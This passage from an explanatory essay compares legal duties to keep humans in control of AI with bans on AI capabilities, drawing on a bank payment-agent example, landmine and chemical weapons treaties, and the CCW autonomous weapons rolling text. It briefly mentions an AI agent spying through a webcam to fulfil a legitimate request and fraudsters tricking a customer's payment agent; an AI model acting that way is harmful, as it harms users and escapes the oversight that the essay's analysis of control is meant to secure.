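# Duties to Keep Humans in Control of AI and Bans on AI Capabilities: Two Ways to Write the Rules

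## What is the difference between a control duty and a capability ban?

Laws that aim to keep people in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main forms. A control duty is a legal obligation to keep a system under a specified form of human control, such as supervision, approval or the power to stop it. A capability ban forbids making, holding or using systems that can do a specified thing, regardless of who supervises them. Two other forms lie between these. A use ban forbids a specified use of a system but leaves the system itself legal. A conditional ban forbids a system until someone has shown that humans can control it.

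The choice between a control duty and a capability ban comes up wherever software acts on its own, including in weapons, workplaces, banks and the most powerful AI models. Some campaigns call for both. In 2020, Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The treaty would combine a general duty to keep human control over the use of force with bans on weapons that by their nature lack such control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to ban certain AI uses and behaviours outright.

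The differences are clearer in a more ordinary case, such as a bank that offers its customers an AI agent that can move money between accounts. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps without fresh instructions for each. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance on such products in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main worry is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed.

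### Acting and refraining

Lawyers distinguish positive obligations to act from negative obligations to refrain from acting. Akandji-Kombe (2007), in *Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, illustrates the difference with a man who dies at an unauthorised demonstration. The state breaches a negative obligation if police officers beat him to death, and a positive one if the police stand by while counter-demonstrators kill him.

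A capability ban is a negative obligation, so the bank can comply by doing nothing. A control duty is a positive obligation, and the bank breaches it by doing nothing, or too little, while its agent runs. The European Court of Human Rights calls doing too little a "partial failure to act". The possibility of partial failure makes positive obligations harder to judge. An inspector can look for a forbidden act, but whether precautions were enough is, at least at the margin, a matter of opinion.

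### What a rule can attach to

A rule about AI can regulate at least four things: a type of system, a capability, a use, or a relation between people and a system.

The treaty against anti-personnel mines bans a type of weapon, explosive devices that a person's presence or contact sets off. Autonomy is hard to ban this way. It is a capability, as Trumbull (2024) points out in *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, and a weapon can have more or less of it, or have it in navigation but not in targeting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits practices rather than the technology itself, so its prohibitions are use bans. The general obligation that Human Rights Watch proposed covers a relation, human control over the use of force, and its drafters chose this so that nobody would have to foresee every future weapon.

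In the bank's case, a rule on a type might cover payment agents built on language models. A rival could avoid that rule by building its agent another way. A rule on the capability, "software that can start a transfer", would cover both agents, but it would also cover standing orders, which have moved money without anyone's confirmation for decades. A rule on use might protect only consumers' savings. A rule on the relation would concern what the customer, or a member of the bank's staff, can see and do while the agent works.

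An AI system can use a harmful capability even when its user has done nothing wrong. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other researchers give the example of an agent that spies through a webcam to fulfil a legitimate request. A ban on misuse would not cover this case, because the user did not misuse the agent.

### The parts of control

"Control" is too vague to check unless a rule defines its parts. Five parts recur: information, time to decide, authority, the power to stop or reverse an action, and responsibility afterwards. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that dominates the weapons negotiations, covers several of these.

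Information means that the person overseeing the agent knows what it is about to do and roughly why. Time means they have long enough to think about it. A supervisor who gets a full explanation of each transfer and two seconds to respond has information but not time. Authority means the overseer is allowed to say no without asking someone else.

The power to stop or reverse an action has to work in practice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button that does not work, and also for cases where a workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the ranking. If a payment cannot be recovered,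 a stop button helps only before the money is sent.

When something goes wrong, a person or a firm must be held responsible, because software cannot be. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes this point about existing US law. Which person or firm should be responsible is still an open question. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026) asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks a customer's AI agent without ever speaking to the customer.

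However, naming a responsible officer does not put that officer in control. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They consider the first three together enough for moral responsibility. An officer who lacks them may still be legally liable, but that liability will not stop a bad transfer.

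Self-control and intention are hard to legislate. A statute can require staffing levels and breaks, but it can hardly require overseers to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer fails the self-control condition through no fault of their own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this as a problem of job design and recommends work that overseers find meaningful, but concedes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

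People can also exercise some control in advance. Human Rights Watch lists limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate, and a bank could likewise restrict the agent to approved payees or cap its daily total. Human Rights Watch considers no single component of control enough on its own.

### Conduct and result

A control duty can require someone to take certain steps or to achieve a certain result. International lawyers call these obligations of conduct and obligations of result. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (2025) found that a state's duty to prevent significant environmental harm is an obligation of conduct. The state must use all means reasonably available to it, including assessing risks and taking account of the science, but it does not have to succeed in preventing the harm in every circumstance.

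A duty of conduct might require the bank to test the agent before launch, train the people who watch it, and review its records every week. A duty of result might require that no transfer above £500 leave without a person's approval. If an unapproved transfer above £500 leaves despite every precaution, the bank has met the duty of conduct but breached the duty of result.

The Court said that neither duties of result nor duties of conduct are automatically more onerous. The two often coexist, and some obligations have features of both. It called the standard of conduct for protecting the climate "stringent". A bank might well find it cheaper to guarantee one click of approval per transfer than to maintain the best available monitoring for years, and the approvals might achieve less than the monitoring.

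### One agent under four rules

Suppose a legislature is considering four draft clauses.

- Capability ban: nobody may make, hold or run an AI system that can start a transfer between accounts.
- Use ban: nobody may use an AI system to move money out of a consumer's savings account.
- Control duty: whoever runs an AI system that can start transfers must ensure that a named person sees each one above £500, has time to refuse it and can block it.
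- Conditional ban: nobody may run such a system until the regulator has accepted evidence that people can control it.

The table assumes the usual starting point, that the authority must prove a breach.

| Rule | What is lawful | What an inspector asks for | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | Agents that read balances or draft a payment for the customer to send | Code, access rights and test results | The authority proves that the system can start a transfer; good supervision is no defence |
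| Use ban | Owning the agent, and running it on a company's own accounts | Records of which accounts the agent drew on | The authority proves that the forbidden use took place |
| Control duty | Running the agent for anyone, with the named control in place | Approval records, staffing, time per decision, a live test of the block | The authority proves that control was missing, mostly from records the bank must keep |
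| Conditional ban | Nothing before approval; afterwards, running the agent on the approved terms | The approval, then the evidence behind it | The bank proves control before launch; the authority need only prove that approval was absent |

The control duty requires the evidence that is hardest to get. As PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An inspector checking the use ban needs only the spending record, which is in the bank's own books. To check human approval, the inspector needs a record of what the shopper authorised, which another company may hold or which may not exist. The FCA seems to be aware of this problem. Its planned framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s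 FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Licensing is the familiar form of the conditional ban. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) describe a system that treats a product as unlawful until the firm behind it proves otherwise. The firm would have to prove security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability, which together cover more than human control. UK finance already has a similar system, in which some agent products may need FCA authorisation at launch and others may need it later, but the requirement depends on the financial activity, not the degree of human control.

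### The objection that the forms are equivalent

A sceptic can say that the difference is only one of wording. Ordering someone to keep a system under control forbids an uncontrolled system, so every control duty is a ban, and a drafter may pick whichever sounds better. Trumbull acknowledges in passing that a duty of meaningful human control over weapons can also be written as a prohibition on weapons designed to operate without it.

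The logic behind the objection is old and respectable. In deontic logic, which studies obligation and permission, the traditional definition makes something impermissible if and only if its negation is obligatory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. Write R for "the bank runs the agent", C for "the required human control is in place", O for "it is obligatory that" and F for "it is forbidden that". Then:

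- the control duty is O(if R then C), which is the same as F(R and not C);
- the capability ban, as far as it concerns running the agent, is F(R), which is the same as O(not R).

So the sceptic is right that a control duty equals a ban on uncontrolled agents, but a capability ban is a stronger rule. Whoever obeys the capability ban, F(R), cannot violate the control duty, F(R and not C), because they have no agent to lose control of. A bank with a well-supervised agent, however, satisfies the control duty and breaks the capability ban.

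If S means "the regulator has accepted proof of control", the conditional ban is F(R and not S). C is a fact about the bank, while S is a fact about paperwork, so either can hold without the other. A careful bank that launches without approval breaks the conditional ban but meets the control duty. A bank whose supervision decays after approval breaks the control duty but still complies with the conditional ban, unless the approval carries continuing terms.

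A duty to control AI and a ban on uncontrolled AI are equivalent on paper, and European human rights cases give some support to sceptics who doubt that the choice between them matters. When residents near Heathrow airport complained about noise, the European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether the state had interfered with their rights or failed to protect them, because the principles were "broadly similar" either way. The Court has also treated refusals of residence permits sometimes as interference and sometimes as failure to act. The label may matter little when a court will weigh competing interests under either one, but a flat ban leaves much less to weigh.

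The drafting still matters in practice, most visibly when the facts are unclear. Suppose nobody can tell whether the bank's supervisors read the transfers they approve or merely click. If the authority must prove a breach, the agent keeps running, whereas if the bank must first prove control, the agent stays off. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, propose putting the burden of proof on the firm, which they call "unlawfulness by default", because policymakers now tend to presume that a firm's AI is legal. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international dialogues among AI scientists, also puts the onus on developers. A conditional ban already places this burden on the firm, but a legislature can add it to a control duty too.

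The phrasing of a rule also affects when it applies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* words its "termination principle" as a prohibition on developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately if human control fails. Elsewhere the campaign describes the principle as an obligation to shut a system down when human control can no longer be ensured. The prohibition applies during development, so a developer could break it years before the obligation came into play. The World Economic Forum piece predicts a similar split in enforcement, with penalties after the event for human misuse and a mix of design requirements, licensing and later penalties for the behaviour of systems.

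Regulators who act after a product launches can harm people who already use it. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and against ChatGPT in 2023, both already had many users. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that some users suffered real distress, so some harm would follow whether or not it acted. Requiring approval before launch avoids this problem but delays access to good products.

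Control duties and capability bans also differ in how a breach is proved. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, positive obligations arise when the authorities knew or ought to have known of a risk, a condition that Stoyanova examines in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*. The rule concerns states, but if a fraudster fools a bank's AI agent with a new trick, a bank under a duty of conduct will likewise argue that nobody could have foreseen it. That defence would fail under a capability ban, because having the agent was already the breach.

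Finally, the remedies differ. A bank that breaches a control duty would normally fix its supervision, compensate the customer and keep the agent. Under a capability ban, it must stop using the agent. Under a conditional ban, the regulator withholds or withdraws permission, and the bank can try to obtain it with better evidence.

### A classification from the weapons debate

Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, groups the options for a treaty on autonomous weapons into three types. States could prohibit a category of weapon, impose a positive obligation such as meaningful human control, or require procedures before deployment, such as legal reviews, testing, risk assessment and training. He expects a prohibition to fail over how to define the weapons. Most countries define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator, a definition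 that may already cover existing missile defences. A positive obligation reduces this problem because it can apply to weapons with different degrees of autonomy, but a minority of states, including the United States, object that human control is only one way to comply with the laws of war.

He favours the procedural route because states already agree that such safeguards are valuable and few carry out weapons reviews. Many governments resist it because they fear that procedures alone would legitimise the weapons.

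In the terms used for the bank, his prohibition is a ban on a type or a capability, and his positive obligation is a control duty. The procedural option is a duty of conduct. It becomes a conditional ban only if a failed review blocks deployment. Otherwise, a government could complete every test and training course on the list and still field a weapon that nobody can control.

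## What do earlier weapons treaties show?

Landmines offer the best comparison of control duties and bans, because governments tried both within two years. In May 1996 they agreed on duties to keep mines under control, and in September 1997 many of the same governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The comparison is relevant to AI because a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Its victim sets it off, and no person decides at that moment whether it should explode.

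### The 1996 duties

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It leaves most anti-personnel mines legal and regulates how armies use them. Whoever lays mines must map the minefield from at least two reference points, keep the records, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and clear or maintain the field once the fighting ends. The protocol also prohibits a few things outright, such as mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, meaning those that give a weaker signal than 8 grams of iron.

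An army that lays mines by hand can fence and mark the area, have soldiers monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. It can instead use mines that destroy themselves. If artillery or aircraft scatter the mines, only the self-destructing kind is legal. The fence works as long as people keep watching, whereas a self-destruct timer lets the designer exercise control in advance.

The protocol requires manufacturers to build the mines so that at most 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

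Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines over farmland and all of them activate. The protocol allows all 10,000 to be live for the first 30 days, up to 1,000 after that, and at most 10 by day 120. If the timer misses 1,000 mines, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail 1% of the time (10% × 1% = 0.1%). This calculation assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. If a bad production batch has faults in both, many more than 10 mines could still work after day 120.

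A field with 10 live mines and 990 dead ones is not much better for a farmer than a field with 1,000 live ones, because a clearance team cannot tell them apart from above and has to treat them all as dangerous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects the idea that a mine can be "safe".

The limits are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, a tester would need to try about 3,000 mines and find none working. Testing the backup alone against its 1% limit would take only about 300, but the result helps only if the failures are independent. Field conditions can also be harsher than a test range. The Israeli M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device, had a claimed failure rate of around 1%, but Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, estimated that about 10% failed in Lebanon in 2006. Even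 a similar field result for a mine would not by itself prove a breach, because the limits in Amended Protocol II apply to how a mine is "designed and constructed".

Several clauses loosen the duties further. Armies need only take "feasible" precautions to protect civilians, and they may weigh military considerations in deciding what is feasible. An army may stop fencing and guarding a minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area. This is reasonable, since nobody can guard a field that the enemy holds, but it means the duty ends when the army loses control of the field. States could also wait up to nine years before applying the self-destruction rules to mines they already owned. A 2004 declaration by Belarus, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, cites that option.

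Under the protocol, governments submit reports and meet every year, and they consult each other about problems, but nobody inspects them. Each government must itself punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol.

### Why states moved to a ban

The CCW works by consensus, and the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996, five months after the protocol, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy hosted 50 states in Ottawa and invited them to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Campaigners and a group of small and middle powers wrote the treaty outside the UN's consensus process, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

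Outside the consensus system, no single state could weaken the text. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a definition that would exclude some American anti-tank weapons with anti-personnel parts. According to the Arms Control Association, the other participants refused to alter the draft significantly. The United States never joined the treaty.

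The Ottawa Treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines defines them in a way that leaves less room for evasion than Amended Protocol II does. The protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. Austria explained in a declaration that "primarily" was there to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-tampering devices, but the word also lets a manufacturer argue that harming people is only a mine's secondary function. The Ottawa Treaty drops "primarily" and deals with those anti-vehicle mines in a separate sentence.

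Human Rights Watch points out that the Ottawa Treaty does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after looking at the target. A Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal with a firing cable but illegal with a tripwire. The ban therefore depends on whether a person decides to fire, and an inspector can usually see this from the trigger without judging how attentive the soldier was. But a soldier can swap the cable for a tripwire in minutes, which weakens the ban.

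Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot opt out of individual clauses. Each year they report the number and types of mines they hold, the location of their mined areas, and their progress in destroying the mines. Under Article 8, a member that suspects another can demand an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, a majority of members can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts.

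Most of the evidence therefore comes from governments. Much of the outside checking comes from Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It records figures and also accusations, such as Thailand's in July 2025 that Cambodia had laid mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it.

### What the ban achieved

The clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 members have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Another 62 members keep some for training and research, which the treaty permits. Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000.

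Clearing mined land, a positive obligation in the same treaty, has gone worse. Of the 32 members with a current deadline, 26 have been working on it for 20 years or more, although the treaty originally gave them ten. Only five members have finished since 2014. This is partly because finding mines in a forest is much harder than blowing them up in a warehouse, and because many of the affected countries are poor or at war. But the extensions also show how the deadline for a duty to act tends to get pushed back. A government that has cleared half its land can point to real work and ask for more time, and at least 13 did so in 2025.

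Casualties are a weaker measure of the treaty's effect. The ICRC credits the treaty with a dramatic reduction, but casualties have risen recently. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, up 10% on 2024 and the most since 2020. That total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and much of the harm is beyond the treaty's reach. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running. In 2024, homemade mines set off by their victims killed or injured 2,077 people, more than any other type, and many of the groups that lay them are not under any government's control. Manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties that year, the most since 2011.

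Some evidence suggests that the ban changed the behaviour of countries outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for years the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Human Rights Watch attributes this kind of effect to the stigma it thinks a clear prohibition creates. It also argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce. The stigma argument is plausible but hard to test, because the United States also had its own reasons for restraint, including an export moratorium from 1992, before the treaty existed.

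### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty, citing growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed. A state can leave six months after giving notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. A few states have joined, most recently Lebanon, and the treaty now has 162 members.

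Just before Poland left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, Prime Minister Donald Tusk announced that the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). Poland also plans to make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, and Finland and Lithuania plan to produce them too. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the departures are more about signalling resolve than about gaining a useful weapon. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, in March 2025.

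Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied in December that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines. The rule on wartime exit was meant for this situation, and it kept Ukraine formally a member but did not stop it from using the mines.

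All five departing states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its duties to mark, record and fence minefields and to build in self-destruction still apply to them. The protocol also covers several military powers that never accepted the ban, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The strongest case for control duties in the landmine record is that, although they restrict less than a ban, they bind states that reject one and continue to bind states that leave one. It is less clear how much protection they give, since Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale while a party to the protocol.

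The old distinction between safe and unsafe mines has also come back. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets commanders decide when and where to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. The Ottawa Treaty bans these like any other anti-personnel mine.

### Lasers and cluster munitions

Other treaties ban part of a class of weapon and place duties on the rest or permit it. In 1995 the CCW states adopted a protocol on blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. For all other military lasers, it imposes a control duty that requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions against blinding people, including training. Some proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons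 have a similar structure.

Human Rights Watch presents the laser protocol as proof that a ban on an emerging technology can be feasible and effective, and notes that lasers are still common in eye surgery and in weapons aimed at equipment. The protocol is good evidence that states can write such a ban without harming civilian uses, but weaker evidence that the ban changed what armies did, because they gave up little. They kept rangefinders and lasers that disable sensors, and accidentally blinding a soldier with one of these does not breach the protocol. The protocol also has no inspectors, so proving a breach would mean proving what a designer intended.

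The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) avoids questions of intention as far as it can. A cluster munition is a shell or bomb that releases many smaller explosives, called submunitions, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The convention bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts any munition that meets all of five conditions:

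- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

A shell with nine five-kilogram submunitions can qualify, but one with ten cannot. Anyone who can examine the weapon can count and weigh the submunitions. There is no permitted failure rate, so nobody has to fire thousands of shells to find out whether a model is legal.

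Because of the third condition, some weapons are legal under the convention partly because they find their own targets. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions, which scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it without an operator's confirmation. The drafters wanted to protect civilians from weapons that scatter explosives over a wide area, and sensors helped with that. A list of technical features addresses the problem its drafters had in mind, but it may permit something that a later generation wants to forbid.

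### Chemicals and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, except when they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Banning substances by name would have crippled industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink but can also be turned into mustard gas. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas against rioters, although the treaty prohibits its use as a method of warfare.

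Intention alone would be very hard to check, so in practice much of the checking depends on the words about quantity. A factory that sells ten tonnes of ink a year but stores 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol has to explain the stockpile, whatever its managers say they intend.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set out what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical does not have to be listed to be illegal as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the lists, yet using it as a weapon is a breach, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian air force for doing so. Likewise, the convention's broad definition already made the nerve agents known as Novichoks illegal as weapons when an attacker used one in Salisbury in 2018, though members added them to the schedules only afterwards.

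OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared military sites and chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. A member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the other cannot refuse, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspection can confirm that a declared stockpile is gone, but not that a government has stopped using chemical weapons. Syria kept using them after it joined the convention, declared a stockpile and handed it over.

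### Reviews before deployment

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) imposes a procedural duty on every party. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers every new weapon, so it already applies to those that contain AI.

Compliance appears to be poor. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but estimates of the number with a regular review procedure are usually around twenty or fewer. The number may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews or even disclose that they conduct them. The United States, which is not a party, has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Reviewers also apply existing law, so they can apply a requirement for human control over a weapon only if the law contains one.

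Software also complicates the timing of reviews. Unlike a rifle, a targeting system that has passed review may behave differently after each update. Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon "new".

### From objects to software

The weapons bans succeeded largely because they cover objects that people can count. A government that blows up a million mines needs factories, money and time to replace them. An AI model is a file, so its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. If the government later leaves the treaty, the model can be running again the same afternoon. The "types and quantities" test for chemicals is also hard to apply to AI, because a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model for legitimate research needs one copy, and one copy is enough for misuse. Plans for verification often start with the computer chips that train large models,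 because chips are physical objects.

A failure rate also means something different for software than for mines. If each of 10,000 mines has a one in 1,000 chance of still working after it should have deactivated, independently of the others, about 10 will work, and rarely more than 20. If 10,000 identical copies of a program meet the same situation, and one situation in 1,000 makes the program fail, the average is again 10 failures, but either all the copies fail together or none do. A limit like the one in Amended Protocol II would treat the two cases as equal. A rule for software would also need to limit how many copies can fail at once, or require a backup that does not share the program's faults.

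The general purpose criterion carries over better to AI as a way of drafting. A legislature could broadly ban AI systems intended for a specified harmful purpose and keep a separate, easily updated list of the systems that developers must declare. A banned system would then remain illegal even if the list were out of date. The ban would still miss harm that nobody intended, as with the agent that spies through a webcam, a problem that hardly arises with chemicals.

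The lessons about drafting and politics do not depend on physical objects. Negotiations that need everyone's consent tend to produce weak duties. A duty to do what is "feasible" will require less in an emergency than it did at the signing. A government that believes its survival depends on a forbidden system will try to withdraw from the treaty, so the drafters need to decide how long the notice period should be and which duties continue after a state has left.

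## How do the autonomous weapons talks combine the two?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014. Many of them favour a "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and impose control duties on the rest. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text with parts of both tiers, after removing some of its strictest clauses to win everyone's consent. In November a conference of CCW members gave the group two more years to turn the text into an instrument, but left open whether that instrument will be legally binding.

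### Where the two-tier approach came from

In 2013, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group added "meaningful" to exclude token control. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The phrase didn't specify how much control is enough, so governments that disagreed about the amount could all support it. This helped the phrase spread but left the disagreement to be settled later.

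Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase, later explained that he meant processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon. If control had to be physical, any missile that steers itself after launch would be uncontrolled, and so would many weapons that armies have used for decades. On Moyes's reading, a commander controls such a missile by learning how it behaves, choosing when and where to fire it, and limiting how long it can search. This makes the standard workable, but compliance is harder to observe than a soldier's hands-on control, because it takes records and interviews to find out whether an army follows its own procedures.

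In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, turned the idea into a treaty design with these elements:

- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- prohibitions on weapons that select and engage targets and by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems;
- positive obligations to keep meaningful human control over all other weapons that select and engage targets.

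Human Rights Watch's 2020 proposal follows the same design. Its examples of weapons that escape control include those that learn in ways their operators cannot understand. It would also ban weapons that select people as targets, even under close supervision, because such weapons would recognise people only through data such as weight, heat or sound.

The ban on targeting people is a capability ban because it applies however well humans supervise the weapon. The ban on weapons that humans cannot control is harder to classify, because it forbids a kind of weapon, but which weapons it covers depends on what control requires.

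### The December 2025 rolling text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took up the two-tier approach. From 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the work from a draft that he kept revising, known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with the caution that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

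Box I of the draft describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Suppose a brigade sends twenty drones to destroy tanks in a valley. The drones count as autonomous even though the commander told them to look for tanks, because the description covers weapons whose target parameters a person has set. It also covers weapons used only to damage objects.

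The bans are in Box III, paragraphs 1 to 4. Paragraph 1 prohibits using autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that for any other reason cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars may be fought. Paragraph 3 prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Both paragraphs repeat rules that already apply to every weapon.

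Paragraph 2 addresses autonomy more directly. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Whether the use is lawful therefore depends on where the army uses the weapon. The same drone might be lawful over open sea, where every vessel within range is a warship, and unlawful over a busy port.

These three paragraphs ban only uses. Only paragraph 4 goes further, requiring states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It probably covers very little, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. A state could legally build the drone that is too unpredictable for the port, because it could use that drone at sea.

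The control duties are in paragraphs 6 and 7. Paragraph 6 calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to comply with the law, and paragraph 7 lists measures to ensure it. For the brigade, these measures would work roughly as follows.

- **Chain of command:** the drones operate under a responsible commander, and a human assesses the legal obligations, including how the drones identify and select targets.
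- **Limits on the operation:** the commander restricts the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, for instance to ten attacks on tanks within two hours.
- **No unapproved changes:** the drones cannot significantly alter their mission parameters without human intervention, even through learning in the field. They cannot decide to add trucks to the list.
- **Deactivation:** someone can deactivate the drones in time, "and/or" the drones destroy or disable themselves.
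- **Perimeter:** the drones stay inside a defined area and attack only military objects.

This is control in Moyes's sense. Nobody approves the individual strikes, and paragraph 7 does not require anyone to. The draft includes every part of control that recurs in other rules except time to decide. It requires that a human be able to assess the law, but it sets no minimum time for that person to consider an attack.

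The "and/or" in the deactivation measure would permit a drone with a timer and no off switch, much as the 1996 landmine protocol permits mines that destroy themselves. A timer set for two hours would not protect refugees who enter the valley after twenty minutes.

The verbs differ between the two tiers:

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "prohibited", "shall refrain" | The bans in Box III, paragraphs 1 to 4 |
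| "is needed" | Human judgement and control as such |
| "should" | The control measures in paragraph 7; legal reviews, testing, training and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny |
| "must" | Taking the bans and measures into account in design, development and use; individual accountability; preventing violations and investigating incidents |

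In legal drafting, "should" normally marks a recommendation. So most of the firm wording is in bans that repeat existing law, while the measures that would add something new are recommendations. Designers "must" take those measures into account, but a designer who considers a measure and rejects it has arguably complied.

### Would control duties be enough without bans?

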